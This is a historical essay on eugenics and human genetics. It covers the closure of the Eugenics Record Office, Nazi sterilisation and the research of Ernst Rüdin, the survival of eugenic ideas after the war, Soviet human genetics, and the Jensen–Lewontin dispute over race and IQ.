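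These men had scientific reasons for what they wrote, but politics had a good deal to do with when they wrote it. Jennings and Pearl began writing to colleagues about the immigration bill in late 1923, when it looked likely to pass, although the genetics they relied on was older. Jennings wrote that well-informed geneticists had abandoned the idea of one gene for each trait ten to fifteen years earlier. Ludmerer concludes that social events contributed more than intellectual ones to the public break. The critics were also doing boundary-work, since they wanted the public to distinguish genetics from the claims that eugenicists made in its name.

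Few of the scientific critics gave up the hope of improving human heredity. Jennings wrote in the early 1930s that the better aims of eugenics were still desirable. Several geneticists signed a statement against racial doctrines at a congress in Edinburgh in 1939, but the Genetics Society of America could never persuade its members to condemn eugenics collectively.

The defence that Davenport knew no better is weak. Thomas Matthew Morgan compared him with the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan and concluded that the two understood scientific method in much the same way, but that Davenport set it aside when campaigning. In a 1928 article on crime, Davenport accepted that environment and heredity both mattered, then spent the rest of it on hereditary cases. Ludmerer is kinder, describing a restless man who started new subjects and never stayed to do the careful work, but still finds it puzzling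 that a reasonable and much-liked scientist never changed his mind.

### What the association cost human genetics

Critics in Britain worried more openly about their own field. Lancelot Hogben, a biologist who took up human genetics in 1930, wrote in 1932 that the word eugenics had become identified with "ancestor worship, anti-semitism, colour prejudice", snobbery and opposition to education. He wanted geneticists to work on preventive medicine instead. J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of mathematical population genetics, hoped that research might one day justify some eugenic measures. But in *Heredity and Politics* (1938) he warned that applying the scanty knowledge then available would "merely serve to discredit the branch of science in which I am working".

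Haldane had reason to worry, because by then research on human genetics in the United States had almost stopped. Pearl's new journal, the *Quarterly Review of Biology*, published only four studies of human genetics before the end of 1940. The American geneticist H. J. Muller cared about human heredity all his life, but he worked on fruit flies and did not encourage his students to study people. Penrose turned down a grant because it came from the Eugenics Education Society, when money for his research was very scarce.

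Technical problems as well as stigma held back human genetics. People have few children and choose their own partners, which makes human inheritance hard to study, and by the 1920s geneticists had found most of the conditions with a simple pattern of inheritance. Ambitious students could get quicker results with fruit flies. Ludmerer admits that he cannot separate the effect of these difficulties from that of politics, but the British case suggests that the technical problems mattered a great deal. Hogben, Haldane, Penrose and Fisher worked under the same stigma, but they or their colleagues had new statistical methods for studying human families without breeding experiments, and their field advanced.

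### The review and the closure

Davenport retired in mid-1934, and the next year the Carnegie Institution asked a panel to review the office. Allen dates the panel's visits to 1930 and 1937, but Eric Isaacs, a later president of the institution, dates its verdict to 1935 in his *Statement on Eugenics Research* (2020). An archived letter dated 3 July 1935 supports Isaacs's date. Dunn, who sat on the advisory committee, wrote it to Merriam, then the institution's president.

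The reviewers wrote that the office was spending too much time and money on "a futile system for indexing" records that might never be of value, and that scientists had published little from them. In his advice to Merriam on the laboratory's future, Dunn called its archives pioneering work and its only unique feature. However, he thought that better diagnostic methods now allowed much more accurate records, and that future work needed closer contact with medicine. He saw no great loss in leaving human heredity to university laboratories if the institution did not want a programme in it.

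Dunn had just been in Germany, where a sterilisation law was in force, and he warned Merriam about it in the same letter. "The genealogical record offices have become powerful agencies of the state," he wrote, and doctors' judgements seemed to serve political ends. He blamed the dictatorship for much of this, but also saw a danger in any programme that committed itself to a policy before doing the research. Laughlin, who had been lobbying for laws for two decades, received a copy of the letter on 1 August.

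American eugenicists then made the association worse. Clarence Campbell, president of the American Eugenics Research Association, praised the Nazis at a population congress in Berlin, as Time reported in *GERMANY*. In 1936 the University of Heidelberg offered Laughlin an honorary degree. He did not travel to collect it, but in his letter to C. Schneider acknowledging the degree, which he signed with his Carnegie title, he thanked a nation that had "nurtured the human seed-stock" of his own country.

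The office nevertheless kept working for more than four years after Dunn's letter. A catalogue of Laughlin's papers, Truman State University's *Box C-4-3*, lists his report for the year to June 1939. The report covered the people of Connecticut, the biology of immigration and the inheritance of racing ability in thoroughbred horses.

Vannevar Bush, an engineer, became president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington on 1 January 1939, according to its *Carnegie Year Book 37*. On 22 March he wrote to Laughlin that a Senate subcommittee wanted to hear him on immigration. Laughlin promised in his reply of 30 March to "take great pains not to commit the Institution to any view". On 1 July the office became the Genetics Record Office, according to the DNALC notes, which removed the embarrassing word "eugenics" from its name but left Laughlin in charge. Bush then pushed Laughlin into retirement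 and withdrew the office's funding, and it closed on 31 December 1939.

Cost can hardly have been the main reason. The closing accounts, also among the DNALC papers, put the net cost at $316,472.69 over 29 years, or about $900 a month. This figure is too low, because it includes the archives as an asset worth about $250,000, and the reviewers had thought them nearly useless. Even without that asset, the office would have cost under $20,000 a year. The institution's budget for 1939 was $1,519,000, according to Time.

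The office's poor data were reason enough for the Carnegie Institution to close it, but they do not explain why the institution waited until 1939. Heron had described the main faults in print in 1913, five years before Carnegie took over the office. In 1936 a committee of the American Neurological Association, also funded with Carnegie money, dismissed much of Davenport's work on mental illness as invalid. By then Davenport, the office's most respected defender, had retired, and Laughlin's health was failing.

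The German connection made the office harder to defend, and Dunn's letter shows that at least one reviewer had it in mind. Eugenics Archive goes further and states that knowledge of the horrors of Nazi eugenics "sealed the fate" of the American movement. Applied to the office, that claim relies partly on hindsight, because in 1939 Americans knew about compulsory sterilisation, the dismissal of Jewish scholars and the persecution of Jews, but most of the killing had not yet happened. The institution also did not act when Laughlin accepted his German degree. It closed the office only after Bush became its president and found that Laughlin was still being asked to speak on immigration. Most likely, the bad data had left the office with few scientific defenders, and Laughlin's politics then gave Bush a reason to act quickly.

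Some of the office's work continued after it closed. In 1932 its researchers had begun measuring the bodies of students at the Tuskegee Institute, a Black college in Alabama, for a study of supposed racial traits that Davenport had planned. Undark reports that the measurements continued until 1944. According to Isaacs, the Carnegie Institution had wound down the last of its eugenics research by that year.

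## What was discredited after 1933, and what carried on

When the Eugenics Record Office closed at the end of 1939, German doctors had already sterilised hundreds of thousands of people and were beginning to kill psychiatric patients. The discovery of these crimes discredited Germany's programme of "racial hygiene", the German term for eugenics, and largely discredited the word "eugenics". But contrary to a common account, it did not end support for eugenics itself. American states went on sterilising people into the 1970s, and several of the best-known geneticists of the post-war years still wanted society to influence who had children.

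### Sterilisation and killing in Germany

In 1932 German officials drafted a sterilisation plan, partly inspired by Harry Laughlin's writings, and on 14 July 1933 the new Nazi government passed a compulsory version. *Kallmann Syndrome* (Benbassat, 2016) describes how doctors and lawyers sat in about 200 genetic health courts, read medical records and decided whom to sterilise, by force if necessary. The law covered schizophrenia, manic depression, hereditary epilepsy, Huntington's disease, hereditary blindness and deafness, serious deformities and "congenital feeble-mindedness". By 1945 doctors had sterilised between 350,000 and 400,000 people, roughly ten times as many as American states had by the early 1940s.

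The killing of psychiatric patients began in 1939 with a secret programme called Aktion T4, after the address of its Berlin headquarters. Doctors starved, gassed or poisoned almost 70,000 patients before August 1941, when the government officially stopped the programme after objections from churches and members of the public. The killing continued unofficially until the end of the war. Benbassat gives an estimate of 200,000 to 275,000 deaths in all, while *Was the killing and forced sterilization of psychiatric patients in nazi Germany a genocide?* (Thys, 2026) puts the total at 300,000.

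### Ernst Rüdin's research

Ernst Rüdin, a Swiss-born psychiatrist, gave the sterilisation law much of its scientific authority. He ran the genealogical department of the German Research Institute of Psychiatry in Munich from 1918 and the whole institute from 1931. In 1933 he chaired the interior ministry's committee on racial hygiene, helped prepare the law and co-wrote the official commentary on it. He had called for the sterilisation of "inferior" people since early in his career, and he wanted his research to supply the scientific case for it.

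His research was much more careful than the Eugenics Record Office's. Between 1922 and 1925 he wrote up a study of manic-depressive illness in 650 families, which Kösters, Steinberg and colleagues (2015) examined in *Ernst Rüdin's Unpublished 1922-1925 Study "Inheritance of Manic-Depressive Insanity"*. Other researchers preferred families with many cases, but Rüdin set out to include every patient admitted to the Munich clinic with the diagnosis since 1904. A second doctor, who did not know the family history, checked the diagnoses. Rüdin also allowed for brothers and sisters who were still too young to have fallen ill. In families with two healthy parents, he counted each sibling under 14 as zero, each one aged 14 to 68 as half a lifetime at risk, and each older one as a whole lifetime:

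0.5 × 1,917 + 118 = 1,076.5 lifetimes at risk

Rüdin counted 80 cases, so the risk was 80 / 1,076.5, or 7.4 per cent. A single recessive gene would have produced about 25 per cent. When one parent was ill, the risk was 23.8 per cent, but a single dominant gene would have produced 50 per cent. He got a closer fit by assuming three genes, but still could not predict which people would fall ill.

Rüdin never published the study. Kösters and colleagues think he most likely withheld it because the figures could not justify the measures he wanted, though he may also have doubted his diagnoses or been too busy with politics. In his commentary on the 1933 law, he relied instead on his 1916 study of schizophrenia in 701 families, which had not shown a simple pattern either. *'Almost nothing is firmly established'* (Chaney, Marks and Wynter, 2024) puts its result at 5 per cent, again far below the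 expected 25. In the commentary, Rüdin described these findings as much more conclusive than he had before and extended them to other illnesses.

Unlike Laughlin, Rüdin had fairly good data. Later researchers have repeatedly confirmed his figures, but the figures did not support his law. Some of his contemporaries judged the research and the politics separately. In 1934 the psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis treated Rüdin's studies as the starting point of psychiatric genetics, although he had sharply criticised the German law in an anonymous article.

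Research at Rüdin's institute became harder to separate from Nazi policy once officials used its patient records to find people to sterilise and kill. Rüdin also supported projects in which doctors killed selected patients so that researchers could examine their bodies. Yudell (2015) writes in *Ernst Rüdin and the State of Science* that Rüdin helped design the "euthanasia" programmes. Kösters and colleagues conclude more cautiously that he knew about Aktion T4 by the end of 1939 and may have influenced the decision to kill, but was not directly involved in preparing or carrying it out. The American military government removed him from office in 1945. Five years later a denazification tribunal classed him as a mere "follower".

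### Did the crimes end support for eugenics?

In January 2023, the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG), founded in 1948, published an account of its own past, *Facing Our History*. Its panel wrote that "public popularity of eugenics collapsed" after the war, when people realised how American policies had inspired Nazi atrocities, and that the society's founders wanted to restore the credibility of human genetics. The panel also documented how far some of those founders had supported eugenics. In ASHG's *Member Letter* (2023), the president told members that the board apologised for this support. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Genetics Society Issues Apology for Ties to Eugenics and Racism*, nine early leaders had held senior positions in the American Eugenics Society, three of them while they were president of ASHG.

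Robert Resta, a retired genetic counsellor, and Diane Paul, a historian of eugenics, praised the American Society of Human Genetics for facing its past but rejected the idea that eugenics collapsed after the war. In *The American Society of Human Genetics Struggles to Face Its Past*, Resta and Paul (2023) pointed out that the history of sterilisation does not fit such a collapse. Benbassat puts the American total at 60,000 operations by the 1960s. States had carried out about 36,000 by the early 1940s, so about 40 per cent came later. North Carolina kept its programme until 1977. However, the officials who ran these later programmes often said little about genetics, so the programmes are better evidence about the survival of eugenic laws than about the standing of eugenic science.

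Resta and Paul also list prominent scientists who kept arguing for control of human reproduction, some into the 1970s. The list includes Francis Crick, Linus Pauling, Julian Huxley and H. J. Muller. Many of these scientists feared mutations. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, and in the past many people who inherited them died before they could have children. Muller thought medicine was now keeping these people alive while radiation added new mutations. In his 1949 presidential address to ASHG, he proposed that the 3 per cent of people with the heaviest burden of mutations should choose not to have children. In the 1960s he revived his old plan for women to conceive with the sperm of outstanding men, and called it "germinal choice".

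Muller insisted on consent, but others did not. Bentley Glass, president of ASHG in 1967, wrote in 1971 that when a child would be gravely disabled, "avoidance of parenthood ought to be mandatory". Some geneticists rejected such ideas completely. Michael Lerner argued in 1968 that everyone carries several harmful mutations, so a programme that excluded all carriers would leave nobody to have children.

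These examples refute the panel's further claim that the scientific community turned against eugenics in horror. They are less useful for judging its claim about the public, because eminent geneticists' opinions don't show what most people thought.

### Franz Kallmann and the society's journal

Franz Kallmann's career is a good test because he held fellowships in Rüdin's department between 1929 and 1935. He was born in Silesia in 1897, the son of a doctor who had converted from Judaism. In 1935 he spoke at the Berlin population congress where Clarence Campbell praised the Nazis. Kallmann proposed extending sterilisation to healthy relatives of people with schizophrenia, to reach carriers of the recessive gene that he believed caused it. If he was right about the gene, this would have made it rarer more quickly than sterilising patients alone, but it meant sterilising far more people than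 the Nazi law allowed.

The Nazis regarded Kallmann as half Jewish, and in 1936 he emigrated to New York, where he set up a department of medical genetics at the state psychiatric institute. His book *The Genetics of Schizophrenia* (1938), in which he thanked Rüdin, covered 13,851 relatives of 1,087 Berlin patients. He reported schizophrenia in 16.4 per cent of the patients' children and 11.5 per cent of their siblings, compared with 0.85 per cent of the general population. The figures were evidence that heredity mattered but, like Galton's family studies, could not rule out the effects of a shared home.

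Kallmann still had a successful career in America. He helped to found ASHG, was its president in 1952 and became a full professor at Columbia University. He also sat on the board of the American Eugenics Society until he died in 1965. After the war he helped Rüdin to clear his name, and wrote that Rüdin "certainly deserved a better fate at the end of a long life". Resta, in an earlier essay, says that Kallmann presented himself in America as a victim of the Nazis. He was a victim, since he had to flee, but he didn't mention that he had supported their policies. His colleagues could easily have found his views on eugenics, which he had published in English in 1938.

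Kallmann changed his methods. He came to see genetic counselling as a short course of psychotherapy and urged counsellors to understand their patients' fears and hopes. But he still wanted the counselling to produce what he called a well-planned family "from a eugenic standpoint".

Eugenicists also funded ASHG's *American Journal of Human Genetics*. Resta, citing the historian Nathaniel Comfort, reports that Frederick Osborn, who led the American Eugenics Society, arranged part of the money through a body that had once been the research association of the Eugenics Record Office. The rest came from the Pioneer Fund, which the textile heir Wickliffe Draper had set up in 1937 to pay for eugenic research. Someone suggested a portrait of Charles Davenport as the frontispiece. In the 1950s another donor, Charles Goethe, sent ASHG small annual cheques to buy memberships for students with high IQs,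 whom he expected to father at least three children each.

Resta's evidence shows who paid for the journal, but not whether the money affected what it printed. In the preface to the first issue, Muller criticised the old eugenics for "translating biological prejudice into action". Geneticists who wanted nothing to do with eugenics would probably still have looked for other donors.

### What counts as eugenics

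Writers disagree about whether eugenics ended in 1945 partly because they define the word differently. If eugenics means state control of reproduction, it survived in the American states that kept their sterilisation laws, while Britain had never passed such a law. Some writers also count private choices influenced by social ideas about health or intelligence. On that definition, eugenics continued after the war in marriage counselling and population control, and may continue today in prenatal testing. Resta and Paul note that until the 1980s most studies of genetic counselling judged its success by whether fewer disabled children were born or by what clients decided about having children. They say that anyone who claims eugenics died in 1945 has already rejected the broad definition, though they do not claim that this definition is correct.

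The definition also affects who counts as an opponent. Muller and Lancelot Hogben attacked the eugenics movement before the war for its prejudices about class and race, and people at the time considered them critics. But both accepted the sterilisation of people with serious hereditary defects, which most people today would call eugenics. In his 1932 speech criticising the movement, Muller also said it was "unquestionable" that "imbeciles" should be sterilised.

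Some geneticists objected mainly to the name. In 1953 James Neel, a leading American human geneticist, turned down Osborn's invitation to join the American Eugenics Society. He wrote that he did not question its objectives but doubted it was time to put them into practice, and that he disliked the connotations the word "eugenics" had acquired.

### How demographers and geneticists parted and met again

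Ramsden traces how this stigma affected the study of population. In 1928 Raymond Pearl founded an international union that brought biologists and social scientists together. When its members re-established it in 1947, social scientists dominated it completely. The American demographer Kingsley Davis edited a major survey of world population in 1945 and told readers it contained nothing on population "quality", partly because so little scientific information existed. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky wrote to L. C. Dunn in 1947 that the only thing left was to withdraw into "a good ivory tower" and come out with great caution.

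Stigma was probably only one of the reasons for the separation. Demographers were turning to rapid world population growth, and surveys were more useful for studying it than genetics. Osborn, a wealthy, self-taught student of population, encouraged them. From 1952 he helped run the Population Council, which paid for much of their research.

By the late 1930s, Osborn had decided that eugenicists should admit their past mistakes and stop calling themselves scientists, to avoid annoying specialists. He also preferred rewards to compulsion. In an early Pioneer Fund project, he had overseen a survey of army pilots and their wives, many of whom said they would have more children if someone paid for the children's education. The American Philosophical Society's *Frederick Osborn* describes how the fund then gave selected families money for schooling. The air corps was all white in 1937, although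 the project looked racially neutral, and historians have described the fund's private mission as white nationalist.

For the wider population, Osborn put his hopes in birth control. Surveys showed that many poorer couples had more children than they wanted. He assumed that social success partly reflected genetic quality, so he expected free access to contraception to improve heredity without anyone having to call a person or group inferior.

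The American Eugenics Society brought population genetics and demography back together through five conferences at Princeton between 1964 and 1969, held with money from the Population Council. Dobzhansky, a well-known opponent of racism, was a director of the society from 1964 and later chaired its board.

According to Ramsden, geneticists and demographers cooperated partly because each group had rivals whose plans might revive the old stigma. Dobzhansky's rival was Muller, whose school held that natural selection had produced one best version of most genes and that most variants were harmful. Dobzhansky thought that a population needed variety to adapt. He often cited sickle cell anaemia, which affects people who inherit two copies of a gene variant. A single copy protects against malaria, so selection keeps the variant common where malaria is widespread. If many genes worked like this,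 there would be no single ideal human type to breed towards.

The demographers' rivals wanted to stop population growth by force. The ecologist Garrett Hardin called the freedom to breed "intolerable", and Davis wanted the state to consider compulsory sterilisation after a fifth child. Demographers at the Population Council replied that such powers recalled Nazi Germany. They preferred voluntary family planning, which suited Osborn too.

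Dobzhansky's alternative was still a form of eugenics. He expected that in a fairer society people would reach occupations that suited their genes, marry people like themselves and pass on their talents. He tested part of this idea on fruit flies, which he divided into a small group called "Aristo" and a larger one called "plebs". In each generation he promoted the best plebs and demoted the worst aristocrats, judging them by how they moved in response to gravity or light. The larger group kept many able flies, which he took as evidence against the old belief that ability belongs to one class. However, the experiment assumed that ability determines who rises, and left out the effects of schooling and inherited wealth.

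Dobzhansky was partly unfair to Muller. He described Muller's plan as an attempt to breed a uniform ideal human being, although Muller also said that he valued diversity. Osborn publicly distanced the society from Muller's sperm bank proposal but expressed support for it in private letters.

Ramsden relies heavily on the society's own papers and may therefore overstate its influence. Some people probably came to Princeton for the science or the funding and cared little about eugenics. The alliance was also short-lived. In 1966 the physicist William Shockley began to campaign for an openly racial eugenics, and Osborn complained that he was encouraging "prejudiced attacks" on scientists in the field. In the quarrels that followed, geneticists and demographers again used the word eugenics mainly to discredit other people's work.

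### The change of names

Institutions dropped the word over several decades, and most of the changes came long after the war.

| Year | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | *Annals of Eugenics*, London | *Annals of Human Genetics* |
| By 1963 | Department of Eugenics, Biometry and Genetics, University College London | Department of Human Genetics and Biometry |
| 1963 | Galton Professor of Eugenics, University College London | Galton Professor of Human Genetics |
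| 1969 | *Eugenics Quarterly*, United States | *Social Biology* |
| 1972 | American Eugenics Society | Society for the Study of Social Biology |
| 1989 | Eugenics Society, London | Galton Institute |
| 2021 | Galton Institute | Adelphi Genetics Forum |

Lionel Penrose brought about the London name changes up to 1963. According to Aylward and colleagues, he avoided writing letters on paper headed "Department of Eugenics". He justified the journal's new title by pointing out that it now printed almost nothing but human genetics. Renaming the department took much longer, because its name was tied to Galton's bequest and the legal complications horrified administrators. By then the department had moved from pedigrees to medical and laboratory research, so the new name described its work better.

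A change of name is poor evidence that an organisation's aims have changed. Osborn accepted a new name for the American society because he thought it would help the old aims. He told critics that voluntary birth control was one of the "great eugenic advances of our time", and that it would have spread more slowly if its supporters had given eugenic reasons for it. Members approved the new name by 94 votes to 15. The society registered the old name in New York to stop racists from taking it over, and Osborn told his son that it would stay in "deep freeze" until someone trustworthy wanted to use it.

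### The Soviet Union

Soviet geneticists could not deal with the stigma by choosing new names and new allies, as geneticists in Britain and America could, because the state itself used the link with eugenics against them. The Russian Eugenics Society began in 1920 at a Moscow research institute. Somov (2025), in *Eugenics or Life*, argues that the authorities supported eugenics at first partly because its hope of transforming human beings resembled their own plans for society. Under Stalin, biological explanations of social problems became unacceptable, and the Eugenics Society was abolished in 1930.

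Human genetics survived for a few years as a branch of medicine. Solomon Levit, a Bolshevik doctor, set up a small office to study human heredity in Moscow in 1928, then spent a year in Texas with Muller. He built the office into what became the Maxim Gorky Institute of Medical Genetics, the first of its kind in the world. Vechnaya Molodost's *The brilliance and poverty of medical genetics* lists its three lines of work as clinical genetics, twin studies and the study of cells.

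The institute had links with eugenics. Several former eugenicists worked there, according to the historian Mark Adams in *The politics of human heredity in the USSR, 1920–1940*. Muller, who had moved to the Soviet Union, wrote to Stalin in 1936 to recommend a programme of artificial insemination. But Levit publicly opposed Nazi ideas about race and eugenics, according to Wikipedia's *Solomon Levit*. A Communist Party meeting still denounced him in November 1936 as a promoter of fascist ideas. The state closed the institute in 1937, the date given in *Human genetics in troubled times and places*. The police arrested Levit and shot him in 1938.

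The charge of fascism may not fully explain his death, because Stalin's purges killed people in every profession. *Lysenkoism against Genetics* (Borinskaya, 2019) reports that many geneticists and agronomists were shot between 1936 and 1938, yet schools and universities went on teaching genetics and research continued. Human genetics, however, lost its main institute about ten years before the state banned all teaching of genetics in 1948. This suggests that the link with eugenics made human genetics more vulnerable.

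For three decades, followers of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected Mendelian genetics, cited the Soviet eugenicists as proof that genetics itself was fascist. Officials did not have to show that Levit's twin studies were wrong, and his colleagues could not safely defend them. Lysenko lost power only in the mid-1960s, and Moscow did not have another institute of medical genetics until 1969.

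## Behavioural genetics as a new field and the dispute over race and IQ, 1950–1994

While the Soviet state suppressed genetics, a small group of American psychologists and biologists built a new field around heredity and behaviour. They knew what eugenicists had done with the subject, and for about a decade they largely kept their field separate from eugenics. In 1969, the psychologist Arthur Jensen published an article on race and IQ that divided the field's members and revived the charge of eugenics, but they continued their research.

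### Mice, flies and a textbook

According to Lindzey, Loehlin and colleagues (1971), in *Behavioral Genetics*, the first sign of the field was perhaps a 1951 handbook chapter by the psychologist Calvin Hall. The first comprehensive textbook was *Behavior Genetics* (1960), by John Fuller of the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, a centre for mouse genetics, and Robert Thompson, a psychologist at Wesleyan University. Loehlin (2009), in *History of Behavior Genetics*, dates the discipline from their book, though only "for convenience".

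Many of the founders studied animals. This allowed better experiments, because they could decide which animals mated and raise them all in the same conditions, and it kept them away from questions about which people should have children. In the best-known experiments, psychologists bred fast maze learners with each other and slow learners with each other, using rats. Within six to ten generations, the slowest rat in the "bright" line learned faster than the quickest rat in the "dull" one. Jerry Hirsch, who had studied under Theodosius Dobzhansky, bred fruit flies that moved towards or away from light. He wanted to know which genes were responsible and how they worked. He saw heritability as a first step at most, and according to Distillations' *Losing the Genetic Lottery* (2023), many of his colleagues agreed.

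The founders also came from many disciplines. In November 1966 geneticists, psychologists and sociologists met for two days at Rockefeller University in New York, and David Glass's volume *Genetics* (1968) contains their papers. Glass wrote in the preface that neither genes nor environment alone could fully explain the variation in behaviour. Steven Vandenberg, who studied twins, told the meeting that psychologists had been wrong to explain differences in performance by "intelligence". He counted at least six separate abilities, including spatial ability, memory and two kinds of verbal skill, and pointed out that a general IQ score depends on the mix of questions in the test.

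Most of the founders wanted to avoid research on race. One of their early collections described it as "procedurally difficult, politically dangerous, and personally repugnant", a passage quoted in New Scientist's *Reaping the whirlwind of Nazi eugenics* (2014). The research was procedurally difficult because researchers cannot raise children of different races in identical surroundings, as they can with mice.

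The break with eugenics was incomplete, however. Dobzhansky, who gave the main address in 1966, was then a director of the American Eugenics Society.

In 1970, a year after Jensen's article appeared, the field gained its own society, the Behavior Genetics Association, and a journal, *Behavior Genetics*. According to Macmillan Learning's *Behavioral Genetics*, Vandenberg founded the journal with John DeFries, who had worked on mice.

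### Jensen's argument

Jensen taught educational psychology at the University of California, Berkeley. In "How Much Can We Boost IQ and Scholastic Achievement?", a 123-page article in the *Harvard Educational Review*, he argued that schools could do very little to raise either.

Jensen began with the tests. In a later summary, *How much can we boost IQ and scholastic achievement?* (1978), he called IQ the best single predictor of success at school and said it also correlated with success at work.

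He then argued that differences in IQ were mostly genetic and put the heritability at about 0.80. In an article for Caltech's magazine, he cited four studies that together covered 122 pairs of identical twins who had grown up in different homes. He reported that, allowing for measurement error, these twins differed by 4 or 5 IQ points on average. Brothers and sisters raised together differed by 12 points, and unrelated children adopted into the same home by 15 or 16.

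From this, Jensen worked out what would happen if everyone grew up in identical surroundings. Two people picked at random differed by about 18 points on average. Heritability is a share of the variance, which is measured in squared units, so the average difference changes with the square root:

with identical surroundings: 18 × √0.80 ≈ 16 points

with identical genes: 18 × √0.20 ≈ 8 points

On these figures, removing every difference in upbringing would narrow the average gap between two people by only 2 points. Jensen therefore expected little from programmes such as Head Start, which gave poor children preschool classes, and said such programmes had already failed to raise IQ.

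Jensen's last step was to explain why Black Americans scored, on average, about 15 IQ points below white Americans. The gap narrowed but did not close when researchers compared children with similar family incomes and schools. Jensen thought that only severe deprivation lowered IQ much, and that most Black children had not suffered it. He concluded that it was "a not unreasonable hypothesis that genetic factors are strongly implicated" in the gap. Time's *Intelligence* printed that sentence for a much larger readership.

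Jensen acknowledged that the heritability studies covered only white people, and he wrote that it was unjust to treat anyone differently because of race. He also thought that poor Black children learned by rote as well as anyone, and wanted schools to use teaching methods that suited them. A column in the Washington Post, *The Meaning of Dr. Jensen's Study of IQ Disparities* (1969), called the article thoughtful apart from a few "incautious" remarks.

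### Lewontin's seeds

Jensen's argument is weakest where it moves from differences among white people to the difference between white and Black people. Richard Lewontin, an evolutionary geneticist, attacked this step in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1970.

If a farmer sows one handful of seed from a well-mixed sack in good soil and another in poor soil, and each plot's soil is uniform, the plants within each plot grow in the same conditions. All the differences in height among them are therefore genetic, and heritability within each plot is 100 per cent. The plants in the good soil will be taller on average, but that difference comes entirely from the soil, because the two handfuls have the same genes on average. Macmillan's textbook illustration *Group differences and environmental impact* shows the same thing with window boxes.

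Lewontin also described the opposite case, as Shen and Feldman (2022) explain in *Diversity and its causes*. If two strains are so inbred that neither has any genetic variation, heritability within each is zero, but the difference between their averages can be entirely genetic. He concluded that the cause of a difference between groups "bears no logical or empirical relation" to heritability within them. In *Herrnstein's Tricks*, a letter to the Harvard Crimson, he said that even a heritability of 100 per cent among white Americans would not affect the question of race.

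The example correctly shows that heritability within each group cannot determine whether the gap in IQ between the groups is genetic or environmental, but it does not show that the gap is environmental.

Jensen replied that he had never claimed otherwise and that Lewontin was attacking a straw man. According to Coe's summary, *Lewontin vs. Jensen debate*, Jensen accepted the logic but distinguished the possible from the probable. He thought that if environment had little effect among white people, it probably did not explain a large gap between white and Black people.

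The force of this reply is easiest to see with numbers. IQ scores have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 15 points. If heritability is 0.80, environmental differences alone would give a standard deviation of 15 × √0.20, or 6.7 points. For environment alone to produce a gap of 15 points, the average Black child's surroundings would have to be 15 / 6.7, or about 2.2, standard deviations worse than the average white child's. That is worse than the surroundings of almost 99 per cent of white children, which sounds unlikely.

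But this calculation assumes that Black and white children's surroundings differ only in the ways that white children's surroundings differ from each other. Black children also faced discrimination for being Black, which white children did not. The geneticist James Crow, whom the *Harvard Educational Review* had asked to respond to Jensen, thought that this difference alone could account for the gap.

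Later evidence weakened Jensen's reply further. Block (1995), in *How heritability misleads about race*, points out that the average IQ in the Netherlands rose by 21 points between 1952 and 1982, far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. By the same arithmetic, the average Dutch environment of 1982 would have to be about 3.1 standard deviations better than that of 1952, or better than all but about one in a thousand of the 1952 environments. Nobody knew what had caused the rise, but it had happened, so high heritability is poor evidence that a large environmental gap is improbable.

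Lewontin and Jensen also argued about motives. Lewontin called Jensen's article an ideological document with an elitist worldview, and Jensen complained of personal attacks. Lewontin then asked what policy would follow if the whole IQ gap were genetic. He thought society should stop treating Black people unequally in any case, and that it did not need genetics to do so.

### Protests and a cautious resolution

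Students burned Jensen in effigy, and he received death threats and for a time had bodyguards. He also had influential readers. *The Cyclical Return of the IQ Controversy* (Serpico, 2021) reports that Jensen told congressional committees that spending on compensatory education was extravagant. Daniel Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon, said that "the winds of Jensen" were blowing through Washington.

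Francis Crick, Jacques Monod and other prominent scientists signed a petition defending research on heredity and behaviour from what they called suppression. Serpico doubts that academic freedom was under attack, because most critics accused Jensen and his allies of drawing irresponsible conclusions but did not deny their right to do research. This understates what happened to Jensen, since by his own account three Australian universities cancelled his lectures in 1977 because of threatened demonstrations.

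The Genetics Society of America, which had about 2,600 members, spent three years on a statement. A first draft from the winter of 1973–74 recalled the sterilisation and immigration laws and said there was no convincing evidence of a genetic difference in intelligence between races. Some members wanted more neutral wording, and by 1976 the text said there was "no convincing evidence as to whether there is or is not" such a difference, a sentence that Provine (1986) quotes as geneticists' settled view. This wording was probably more accurate, but it gave the public little guidance. The society published the statement only in its own journal, and it had little influence.

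### How the dispute split the field

In *Misbehaving Science* (2014), the sociologist Aaron Panofsky studied how the dispute affected behavioural genetics. He used documents and interviews with practitioners to follow five major controversies, starting from the field's origins. He found that Jensen's article had turned a cooperative field into "an archipelago of mutually distrusting groups", as he put it in a UCLA Luskin interview (*Aaron Panofsky Explores Controversies in "Misbehaving Science"*).

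Jensen had drawn on research from every part of the field, including work on mice, so even people who never studied IQ had to respond. Some left the field, while Hirsch and other animal researchers wanted to shun Jensen for his politics and poor science. Another group kept some distance from his claims about race but accepted him as a colleague, and over time this group shut out the dissenters. By the mid-1970s heritability, which Hirsch had considered only a starting point, was the field's main preoccupation.

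Panofsky partly blames outsiders' attacks, which often condemned the whole of behavioural genetics instead of particular studies. Practitioners with left-wing views therefore defended colleagues whose opinions they disliked, for fear that the whole field would collapse. *Review of Misbehaving Science*, in Medical Anthropology Quarterly, describes this as one of his main insights. Researchers then found it hard to tell useful criticism from hostile criticism and became reluctant to criticise one another. Goodstein had noticed the same reluctance among cold fusion researchers. Behavioural geneticists also had low status and limited funding, so publicity became an attractive reward, and those who sought it set off new controversies.

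This account explains much, including why nobody could discipline colleagues who made wild claims, but it is less convincing about the timing. Practitioners told Panofsky that Jensen's article had shocked them, but they were recalling it several decades later. Some animal researchers may have left because neuroscience offered them better ways to study how genes affect behaviour. Panofsky thinks the topic itself was not the problem, since neuroscientists have resisted politicisation much better. But neuroscientists have had less politicisation to resist, because they seldom compare the abilities of races or social classes.

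Practitioners deny that their work is political or makes people give up on social programmes. One told Panofsky that people feared research on the genetics of reading disability would reduce support for special education, which was "exactly the opposite of what we have in mind". DeFries's career supports this, as he moved from studying mice to studying reading disabilities and co-founded a research centre on learning disabilities in 1990. Panofsky does not think that political motives explain the field's behaviour.

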